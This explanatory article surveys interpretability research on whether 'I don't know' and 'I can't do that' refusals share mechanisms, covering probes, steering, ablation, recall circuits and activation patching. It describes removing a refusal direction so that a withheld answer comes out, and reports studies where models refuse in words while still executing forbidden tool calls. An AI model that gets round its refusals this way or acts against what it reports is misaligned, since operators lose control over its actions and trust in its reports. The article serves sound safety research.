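# "I don't know" and "I can't do that" in language models: whether knowledge and permission are separate

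## Two kinds of non-answer and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models further to serve as assistants, partly by teaching them when not to answer. Researchers call such a non-answer a refusal or an abstention, and have mostly studied it in two separate lines of work. Those studying hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, asked whether a model admits that it does not know something, while those studying safety asked whether it turns down harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the two kinds of refusal read much alike, and that because they were studied separately, it remained unclear whether the same internal process produces both.

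"I can't help with that" would be a natural reply to each of the following harmless requests, so the wording alone cannot show why a model didn't answer. One user asks who directed *The Tin Lighthouse of Varna*, a film that does not exist. Another asks a furniture shop's chatbot for a pancake recipe, but the shop has instructed the model to discuss only orders and deliveries. The shop is the operator, meaning the business that deploys the model and writes its standing instructions. A third user asks whether the 8:15 to Leeds has left, but the model has no access to live train data.

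The model declines each request for a different reason. In the film example, it lacks the fact, so declining is a *knowledge refusal*, which some papers call epistemic abstention. In the train example, it lacks the means, so declining is a *capability refusal*. The model could write the pancake recipe, but it declines because the request is not permitted. This is usually called a *safety refusal*, even when the request is harmless, because most research on prohibition concerns dangerous requests.

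### Not able and not allowed

The difference is easier to miss in English because "I cannot" can mean either "I am not able to" or "I am not allowed to". A chatbot that says it cannot provide a recipe is describing a rule as if it were a lack of ability.

Automatic counts of refusals have the same ambiguity, since "I cannot" can be counted as a refusal of any kind in one study and as a missing capability in another. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of refusals to harmless requests, counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with a phrase from a fixed list, which includes "i cannot" and "i'm not able" as well as "it is not ethical" and "it's impossible". *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) treats similar wording ("I cannot", "I am unable to", "I don't have access to") as a sign of a missing capability. By that measure, 138 of 450 labelled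 conversations (30.7%) contained at least one such refusal, and the share rose to 62.9% where users wanted something other than text, such as an image.

Researchers have tried to improve on this with several classifications. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason given in the reply. Capacity-based refusals cite missing tools, access or knowledge, or the lack of a body or feelings. Policy-based refusals cite the model's rules, ethics-based refusals say that the act itself is wrong, and bare refusals give no reason. The stated reason may not be what caused the refusal.

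Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide their 16 categories into two families, based on the two senses of "cannot". In the "cannot" family, the model lacks a skill, an input or output channel, or some piece of information. In the "should not" family, the request is off limits, for example because it is illegal or invades someone's privacy. The pancake recipe belongs to a "should not" category called chain of command, which covers requests the operator has ruled out. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to follow operators' instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). Von Recum and colleagues dropped chain of command from their annotated data, partly because most public training datasets contain no operator instructions. A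 ban on pancake recipes would be the cleanest test of permission because the request is harmless, but the experiments on prohibition mostly use harmful or sensitive requests.

The two families also overlap. A text-only model asked for a graphic image could decline because it cannot produce images or because it should not produce that content, and either reason would be enough. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that no list of intuitive reasons for refusing could be both complete and free of such overlaps, and they allowed a refusal to have several labels.

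The classification that researchers have carried furthest into the study of model internals comes from Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, who define abstention simply as the refusal to answer a query. They trace it to three sources:

- *The query.* It may be ambiguous or incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?"), or nobody could know the answer ("What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?").
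- *The model's knowledge.* The question has an answer but the model is unlikely to get it right, as with the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, whom Wen and colleagues chose as a little-documented person.
- *Human values.* An answer might compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or the question treats the model as a person ("Can you promise to keep my secrets?").

CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, covers similar requests but categorizes them differently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) count 6,526 prompts in it, of which 2,596 raise safety concerns. The rest are 1,500 *humanizing* requests, which treat the model as a person; 1,092 *incomplete* requests; 1,049 *unsupported* requests, which exceed the model's capabilities; and 289 *indeterminate* requests, which Joad and colleagues group with the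 incomplete ones as too vague or ambiguous to answer. They classify humanizing requests under capability limits, reasoning that such requests presuppose a body, whereas Wen and colleagues classify the same sort of request under human values. Switching schemes could therefore be enough to change the result of a comparison between "capability" and "values".

The film, the recipe and the train come out as follows.

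| Request | Wen and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues | Li and colleagues, if the reply gives the true reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of an invented film | The query or the model's knowledge | "Cannot": missing information or invalid premise | Capacity-based |
| Recipe that the operator forbids | No exact place; human values is nearest | "Should not": chain of command | Policy-based |
| Departure of a train, without live data | The model's knowledge | "Cannot": input and output channels, or missing information | Capacity-based |

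The invented film is hard to classify. Nobody knows who directed it, but the fault arguably lies in the question. Experimenters still use invented people and works as their standard example of ignorance, because they can be sure that the model never learned the answer. A model may not treat an invented film the way it treats a real but obscure one, however. The models' own judgment is of limited help here. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions and found that even the best struggled to distinguish a defect in the question from a limit of their own.

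### Three questions that often run together

Wen and colleagues also express their scheme mathematically. For a query x and a draft answer y, let a(x) measure how answerable the query is, c(x, y) the model's confidence in the answer, and h how well the query and answer accord with human values. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully if any is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise, a function M chosen by the designer weighs them against one another and sets the degree of abstention.

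This plan for a well-behaved system has separate checks that feed one decision. Nobody writes such a plan into a language model. The model learns its behavior in training, so whether it has separate checks is an empirical question. The question of whether knowledge and permission are separate in a trained model includes at least three smaller ones.

Factual recall means producing something stored in the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), such as the director of a real film. Task execution means applying an operation to material in the prompt, such as translating a sentence or sorting a list. A model might be good at one and poor at the other, and this difference in ability is unrelated to refusal.

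A model can decline to give a fact it has stored. It can also answer without having the fact, which is how many hallucinations arise. Both cases suggest that whether a model answers depends on more than whether it has stored the fact.

*Is declining from ignorance separate from declining because of a prohibition?* This question compares two decisions, and a yes to the previous question does not settle it. Suppose a model had one gate for all its answers, which closed on a signal of either ignorance or prohibition. Recall would then be separate from the decision to answer, but the same gate would produce both kinds of refusal. Evidence that a model "knows but won't tell" is therefore compatible with either one gate or two.

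### Reading a model's activations

The evidence comes from inside the model. A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its values at a given moment are called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. Researchers usually read the vector at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request but before it has written anything.

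A *direction* is a line through this space along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is to take two groups of prompts, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

direction = (mean activation of prompts to refuse) − (mean activation of prompts to answer)

Arditi and colleagues (2024) first used such *difference-in-means* directions for refusal, comparing harmful and harmless instructions. The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the groups, so if the prompts to refuse are also longer, ruder, or about different subjects, the direction will mix those properties with refusal.

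Matched controls address this problem. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about the nonexistent novel *Starlight Reverie*. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The knowledge version names a target that does not exist, and the safety version names a real and sensitive one. Each version has a control that changes as little as possible to make the request answerable or harmless.

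With a direction for each kind of refusal, researchers can ask how far the two point the same way. *Cosine similarity* measures this. It multiplies the directions number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths. A toy model with two numbers per activation is enough to show it:

- Questions about invented films average (6, 4) and questions about real films average (2, 1). The knowledge direction is (4, 3), with length 5.
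- Forbidden requests average (3, 7) and permitted ones average (3, 2). The safety direction is (0, 5), also with length 5.
- The cosine similarity is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6.

A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean a right angle. At 0.6, the safety direction has a component of 0.6 along the knowledge direction and a component of 0.8 at right angles to it (the squares add up to 1). Researchers could reasonably call that either a large overlap or a large difference. But two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.6 would be far from chance. An angle describes the layout of activations but doesn't show what the model does with them.

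A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations at all. It is typically a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a cut-off. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as "real film" and "invented film", and test it on prompts it was not trained on. They can also train a probe on one kind of refusal and test it on the other, as Son and colleagues do. A probe that uses enough numbers may score well by luck, so they compare their probes with others trained on shuffled labels.

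A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could surely detect from the activations whether the film question was in French or English, even if the language had no effect on whether the model answers.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many components, nearly all of them at zero for any given prompt. Researchers call these components features or latents, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. To find the features that go with refusal, Joad and colleagues compare how often each one is active on prompts that the model rightly refuses and on prompts that it rightly answers. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. This method can show that two refusals share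 some features and differ in others, which a single angle would not show.

Training the autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to study models for which someone has already published a set. Joad and colleagues had to leave one of their three models out of this analysis. Feature names also need care, because people or other language models assign them after looking at examples. Some of the features in that study were labeled as being about harm when the examples came from one dataset and about capability when they came from another.

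### Changing the activations

To learn what an activation does, researchers change it and watch the output. *Steering* adds a direction to the activation:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction (scaled to length 1)

In the toy model, the knowledge direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5 times this vector to the average for real films, (2, 1), gives (6, 4), the average for invented ones. If the model then declined to name the director of a film it knows, adding the direction would be *enough* to cause a refusal. A negative strength moves the point in the opposite direction.

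*Ablation* removes a component, either by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along a direction or by setting a feature to zero. Removing the knowledge direction from the toy model sends both film averages, (6, 4) and (2, 1), to the same point, (0.24, −0.32), so the averages no longer distinguish invented films from real ones. If the model stops declining as a result, its knowledge refusals depended on that direction. The averages for forbidden and permitted requests also move closer together, from 5 apart to 4, because the two directions overlap, and researchers have to interpret this kind of partial damage in real experiments.

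Unlike probes, interventions show that changing an activation can change behaviour, but they do not show that the model's ordinary refusals arise this way. A strong intervention can produce activations that no real prompt would, and the output may become incoherent. Itai and colleagues therefore mark every setting in which more than 10% of replies collapsed, for example into repetition, and check that random directions do not produce the effect. Joad and colleagues state that they use steering and ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and do not claim that refusals normally depend on it.

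### Dissociations and the three views

Neuropsychologists infer how the brain is organised from the abilities that injuries impair, and their standard for deciding whether two abilities are separate also applies to interventions on models. In a *single dissociation*, a disruption impairs ability A but leaves ability B intact. For example, an ablation might make a model invent directors for non-existent films while it still refuses forbidden requests. That would suggest the two kinds of refusal are separate, but both might rely on one mechanism, with safety refusals trained so heavily that they survive damage that stops knowledge refusals.

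A *double dissociation* adds the reverse case, in which another intervention impairs B and leaves A intact. Greater robustness of one refusal can't explain both results, because each refusal survived the intervention that impaired the other. The two could still have something in common, since a shared early stage with two later branches would give the same pattern if each intervention hit a different branch. A low cosine similarity is not a substitute for a double dissociation, because measuring it doesn't disrupt anything.

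The literature contains three competing views of refusal. On the *separate-mechanisms* view, ignorance and prohibition lead to refusal through different internal components, so one kind of refusal can fail while the other still works. On the *shared-mechanism* view, which Son and colleagues' account largely supports, a common process commits the model to refusing, and the reason mainly shapes what follows. On the *poor-connection* view, a model's activations often encode that a question is unanswerable or a request harmful, but this information has only a weak or unreliable effect on whether the model refuses.

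## Recalling a fact and carrying out a task

Naming a film's director is an example of recalling a fact, and sorting a list of film titles is an example of carrying out a task. Whether these are one capability depends on what the model does between the prompt and the answer.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts that write to the residual stream. *Attention* brings in information from earlier token positions, through a set of attention heads that can each pick out different positions. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position by itself. The two parts add their outputs to what is already there:

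new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts through these parts in two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, each of which stopped just before a fact that the model then supplied correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". The model gets there in three steps:

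1. *Early layers enrich the subject.* The vector at "Music", the last token of the company's name, fills up with associations to the company. The early MLPs supply most of them.
2. *The relation reaches the last token.* Attention carries the information that the sentence is about ownership to "by", the position from which the model predicts the next word.
3. *Attention extracts the attribute.* In later layers, attention heads at "by" read the vector at "Music" and bring "Apple" across.

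To check the first step, Geva and colleagues translated the subject's vector into words, using the projection the model normally applies to its last layer. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across all subjects, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off the early MLPs at the subject's position, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention there. The translation into words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

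For the other two steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, over several neighboring layers at a time. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. In GPT-2, on 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the model's answer as its top word, but in the subject's own vector that answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The vector at "Music" thus holds "Apple" among many other things, and the model has to select it.

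Later studies keep this outline but suggest that the components' roles vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but found that attention in the earliest layers contributed more in Qwen-based models. They added noise to the subject, then restored one component at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring early attention in the Qwen-based models recovered much of it, but cutting out the same attention layers in a second test made little difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that the second test hadn't fully suppressed attention. A stronger test, which zeroed the outputs of five layers at once, gave results consistent with the first. The Qwen result is therefore plausible, but it depends on which test one trusts.

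Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a fact. For example, they gave the model "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and fed the layers outside the set they were testing activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", those layers were not needed. In this example, the search jumps from the input straight to layer 4, then to layer 8. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had at least one alternative route, usually longer and deeper in the network. Because of this redundancy, a model in any ablation experiment may still produce a fact after researchers remove the route it normally uses.

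### How researchers move a task between prompts

The standard evidence on how models carry out tasks comes from prompts that show a task by example, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer that it should give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues asked whether the model forms an internal representation of the task that they could extract and use elsewhere (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023).

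They first recorded the average output of each attention head, at the last token, over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J they kept the 10 heads (out of 448) with the largest effect across tasks, and added up their averages:

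function vector for a task = sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task

Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a different prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, made the model perform the task. With only an input word and no examples, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only inputs that the model solved when given ten examples, so they measure how often the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

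The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to specify an operation that later layers carry out, rather than contain the answer.

A 2025 paper, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found limits to how general this is. The vectors tend to be active only at particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, so they don't continuously record what the model is doing. The paper's function-vector results held for Qwen3 models, but the same method failed to get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples.

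### A factual question contains a task

One of the six tasks was to give the capital of a country. This is an operation that turns one word into another, but it also requires factual recall, because the model can't derive "Amsterdam" from "Netherlands". The capital vector was the most effective of the six in GPT-J, with an accuracy of 83.2%. Given the opening "When you think of Netherlands," the unmodified model continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, while the model with the vector continued with Amsterdam.

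The vector is the same for every country, so the model can't get "Amsterdam" from it. When Todd and colleagues translated the vector into words, they got capitals (Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid). To test whether it only makes capitals in general more likely, they built new vectors that translated into nearly the same words. These were much less accurate, at 58.1% or 29.0% depending on how many words they matched, so the original vector must also carry some information about the operation. The link between the Netherlands and Amsterdam comes from the rest of the model.

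This fits the recall pathway. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation acts as the operation and is applied to the enriched subject. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) describes recall as a function call in which the subject is the argument, the relation is the function body and the answer is the return value. Sometimes the prompt doesn't state the relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model must infer that the relation is nationality before it can retrieve the fact about Curie.

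How separate are the operation and the stored fact? Three results suggest that researchers can pull them apart, at least to some extent.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the model's internal state just before it wrote the second name. Probes that read the output of individual attention heads were right about 90% of the time in four models. Probes that read only the part of that output from the subject's last token were right about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the answer position from elsewhere in the prompt.

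The second result comes from controlled training experiments in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). The vector for each subject stored all of its attributes together, and the MLP learned to select the one that the relation specified. The same MLP worked on entirely new sets of facts without retraining, so it hadn't simply memorized the facts. This reverses the roles that Geva and colleagues gave to MLPs and attention, which is a reason not to assume that the same type of component handles storage or selection in every model.

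Todd and colleagues also tried arithmetic on function vectors. Given a list of countries, the model had to name the capital of the last one. They built a vector for this from simpler tasks, as follows:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

The combined vector reached 60% accuracy in GPT-J, compared with 32% for the model given ten examples and 15% for a vector extracted directly from the combined task. Choosing an item from the prompt and looking up its capital therefore behaved like separate parts that could be recombined. But the equivalent vector for translating the last word into French reached only 6%, compared with 45% for the model given examples.

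Evidence also suggests that recall tasks and other tasks can be triggered in the same way. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) used task vectors, which are closely related to function vectors, to raise accuracy without examples from 6.6% to 63.3% on knowledge tasks and from 14.1% to 84.7% on algorithmic ones. Different heads may still carry out the two kinds of task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) studied other architectures and hybrids, comparing tasks that need stored knowledge with tasks that depend on understanding the prompt. In all but one of the models, different heads were important for the two groups.

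### What breaks when researchers remove memorization

If recall and execution depend on different weights, it should be possible to damage one and spare the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They changed a model to stop it from reciting passages of its training data word for word, then measured what else the change had damaged.

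Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error grows when its weights change in a given direction. A memorized passage often depends on a few very sensitive directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they contribute little to the average curvature over many texts. Directions that many texts use have a higher average. Merullo and colleagues split MLP weight matrices into components, ranked these by average curvature, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. In the main experiment they edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature.

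The effects on different abilities, as a share of the unedited model's accuracy, were:

| Ability | What the model has to do | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Apply rules, for example to a true-or-false expression | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | Find a fact in a text that comes with the question | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | Recall a fact from its weights | 74–86% |
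| Arithmetic | Calculate with numbers | 66–74% |
| Memorized passages | Continue a text word for word | 3–16% |

The most useful comparison here is between open-book and closed-book questions, because the model can be given the same trivia question with or without the relevant Wikipedia page. It has to understand the question and produce an answer in both conditions, so the larger loss of accuracy in the closed-book condition suggests that recall itself was impaired. The loss also varied by type of fact. Accuracy changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies.

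Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and procedures, because it is a procedure but the edit impaired it more than it impaired recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need its own narrowly used weights. They say they have to speculate about why some tasks are more fragile than others.

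This is a single dissociation, as described in the previous section. The edit harmed recall and largely spared logical reasoning, but no matching edit harms reasoning and spares recall. Logical reasoning could therefore be harder to damage. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it was not perfectly targeted.

### Which documents the answers come from

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the training data to study this question. They put 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation.

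For each answer, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the answer's probability. Retraining the model without each document in turn would give exact effects but is not feasible, so they used influence functions, which approximate those effects from the model's gradients. They then checked whether the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

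The answers to factual questions appeared among the most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. The answers to mathematical questions appeared there only twice for the smaller model, both times spread over separate documents, and never for the larger one. Gaps in the data don't fully explain this. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found documents containing the result of a step, but those documents had not ranked among the most influential.

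Documents that showed how to do the mathematics did rank highly. Those that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For factual questions, the documents that helped mostly differed from one question to the next.

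This makes it less likely that models do simple arithmetic by looking up memorized sums, one of the explanations Merullo and colleagues considered. The explanation remains possible, because the two studies used different models and problems. Ruis and colleagues also examined only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered a great deal for reasoning. They give reasons to doubt this, including the consistent pattern across slope questions, but do not claim to have ruled it out.

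### How far the two separate

On today's evidence, recall and execution are probably best described as partly separable parts of one process. An edit can weaken a model's memory for facts while leaving it nearly as good at reading a passage or following a rule, and the two abilities draw on training data in different ways. But they also overlap. Answering a factual question involves carrying out an operation, arithmetic shares some of the fragility of memory, and models learn facts and procedures from the same text at the same time. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) treats this entanglement as a problem to fix by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language.

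None of these experiments tests permission, because they all use questions the model is allowed to answer. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, and Todd and colleagues measured function vectors on inputs the models could already solve. Ruis and colleagues included factual questions that the models got wrong, but they studied the influence of pretraining data and not of later fine-tuning, when developers teach models much of their refusal behavior.

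Merullo and colleagues damaged the model in their experiment, but even that didn't test how it decides whether to answer. When the edited model fails to name a chief executive, a lower accuracy score doesn't show whether it made up a name or said that it didn't know. And if an operator forbade the model to name chief executives, the ban could take effect before or after the model retrieved the name. Testing this requires requests that the model declines even though it has the answer.

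### Saying and doing

A separate line of research compares what a model writes about an action with whether it performs the action. Sometimes the two differ because the model lacks the ability to perform the action reliably. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that can explain how to multiply two numbers but often multiply them incorrectly. It reports that requests for an explanation and requests for a calculation produce activations in different regions of activation space, and concludes that explanation and calculation work as independent systems. The failure is real, but the difference in activations doesn't establish that the systems are independent. "How do you multiply two numbers?" and "What is 56 × 76?" are different kinds of prompt, and their activations would probably differ even if they shared some machinery.

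Gaps between what a model says and what it does with tools are mostly about permission. A tool call is a structured output that other software carries out, such as a database query or a payment. Suppose the furniture shop gives its chatbot access to customer orders but forbids it to cancel them. The chatbot could write that it can't cancel an order but cancel it anyway. The chatbot is able to cancel orders, so its failure is not following the rule.

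*Mind the GAP* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this combination, in which a model refuses in words but executes the forbidden call. Two studies from October 2026 measured it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that, in the worst cases, the gap reached 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on harmful requests where they could call a search tool, and reports a rate of 33.6% for declining in words after the call had gone out. The two percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. A search is a milder action than a payment or a deletion, but in all three cases a deployer can't assume from a written refusal that the model took no action.

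*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models still register harm when they have tools, but refuse far less reliably than in conversation. Harmfulness was readable from the activations in both settings. Much of the difference in refusals appeared as soon as the model was in an environment with tools, before anyone had explicitly told it to carry out the request.

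Another possibility is that the internal signal for refusing gets weaker. *Behavior Beyond Text* found this in four of five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But in all but one model, most of the unsafe calls still went ahead when the researchers restored the signal. Where restoring it helped, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, steering along the direction for written refusals affected tool calls differently from model to model. Training on written refusals sometimes carried over to tool calls, but this result comes from a pilot with one run per setup.

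Refusing in words and withholding an action are therefore at least partly separate in models that can do both. Both are ways of expressing safety refusal, so we can infer little from this about how safety refusal relates to knowledge refusal. The equivalent test for ignorance would be to ask the shop's chatbot about an order whose number it doesn't have, and see whether it writes that it doesn't have the number but still sends the database an invented one.

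## The view that knowledge and permission are separate

Suppose the furniture shop forbids its chatbot to name the company's chief executive, and a customer asks for the name anyway. The separate-mechanisms view holds that the model retrieves the name much as it would without the rule, and another process stops it from writing the name. When the same chatbot declines to name the director of an invented film, there is no name to block, so something else must make it decline.

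The evidence for this view is uneven. Several experiments suggest that a model can have an answer without giving it. The idea that ignorance and prohibition cause refusals through different mechanisms is harder to test, and its most direct support comes from one workshop paper.

### A withheld answer is still there

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of withholding in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, pairs of prompts that contained the same question and the same two options, A and B. In one prompt, they told the model to answer with a letter. In the other, they told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write a one-word refusal instead. The questions were answerable and the instruction was the only reason to decline, so the test is similar to the ban on pancake recipes.

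The model obeyed the instruction and never gave the right letter, so its answer rate was 0.000. Liu and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. They measured how much the probe could recover about the right letter:

information recovered = H − average of −log₂(probability the probe gives to the right letter)

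H is the uncertainty before looking at the activation, which is 1 bit when the two letters are equally likely. A probe that guesses, giving each letter a probability of 0.5, recovers 0 bits, and one that is always certain and right recovers 1 bit. The probe in this experiment recovered 1.000 bits. Probes did no better on simple tasks that the model was allowed to answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

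This score is unlikely to be luck, because Liu and colleagues tested their probe on held-out prompts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that probes trained on shuffled labels still reached 100% on their training prompts, but only about 50% on new ones.

A more serious objection is that the model may not use what the probe finds. In Liu and colleagues' own data, when the model was refusing, it scored the right letter (A or B) above the wrong one only half the time, no better than chance. The model's output step was not using the answer that the activation contained.

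Linear probes can also recover some of the content that models refuse to give for safety reasons, as Shrivastava and Holtzman found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025).

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

Liu and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out what keeps the answer out of the reply. They ran both prompts, saved the activations, and copied activations from one run into the same layer and position of the other. Unlike a strong steering vector, a copied activation is one the model produced itself.

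The researchers first copied an activation from the answering run into the refusing run, at the last token only. At the best layers, changing this one position was enough to make every reply begin with the right letter, although half of the replies also contained words of refusal.

This does not yet show that the answer came from the refusing run, because the copied activation came from a run in which the model was about to write "A" or "B" and may have brought the letter with it. Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem better in another intervention, for which they averaged the difference between the refusing and answering runs over 256 pairs of prompts. When they removed this average direction from refusing runs, correct answers rose from 0% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 4 models at the most effective settings, and to 50% in Mistral-7B. An average over many questions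 cannot indicate which letter is right for a particular one, so the right letters must have come from the refusing runs themselves.

Going the other way was harder. When Liu and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the refusing run into the answering run, correct answers fell to 50%, 34% or 0%, depending on the layer, but the model never wrote a refusal. They then copied more positions at the layer where the fall had been smallest:

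| Activations copied from the refusing run | Correct answers | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 50% | 0% |
| Last two tokens | 17% | 66% |
| Last three tokens | 0% | 84% |
| Last four tokens | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows show the "broken symmetry" of the title, since copying one position is enough to make the model answer, but making it refuse takes several. The last row complicates this pattern, because copying still more of the refusing run made the refusal disappear. Liu and colleagues suggest that the positions may interfere with one another, and they don't claim that wider patches always work better.

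Liu and colleagues' headline figure, a gap of 0.50 between the two directions, is also hard to interpret because it comes from the model's scores for the two letters, not from its written replies. Copying the refusing activation into the answering run brought the comparison of letters to 0.50, which they count as a failure to restore the suppression. But an ordinary refusing run also scores 0.50, so one could equally say that the suppression transferred completely. The written replies support the narrower claim that a change at one position can stop the model from answering but does not make it refuse.

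Length alone probably doesn't explain why a refusal takes more patching to impose than an answer, even though an answer is a single letter and a refusal has to hold together over several tokens. In one control experiment, the model had to write a full sentence beginning with A or B, and copying one activation was enough to impose the sentence that the overriding instruction demanded. In another, the instruction told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and patches at one position then worked in both directions. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on refusing, and not on following a second instruction that overrides the question. Liu and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that developers train refusals as whole replies, which may spread the habit of refusing over many positions and leave the stored answers mostly untouched.

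The average direction had similarly uneven effects, although it accounted for 84% to 89% of the differences between the paired runs, by squared length, and so looked like a single switch. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding it at moderate strength stopped every correct answer, but refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, adding or removing the direction had no effect on the replies at the layers tested. Patching one position in these larger models still changed the letter scores at some layers, but not what the models wrote. The main result is therefore well supported for a few mostly small models, but much less so for larger ones.

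### Did the model recall the answer?

The prompt contained both options, so the model only had to pick one. It may have used stored facts to do so, but the experiment doesn't trace a fact from the weights to a refusal the way Geva and colleagues traced facts to an answer. It shows only that a model can work out which option is right and not say so.

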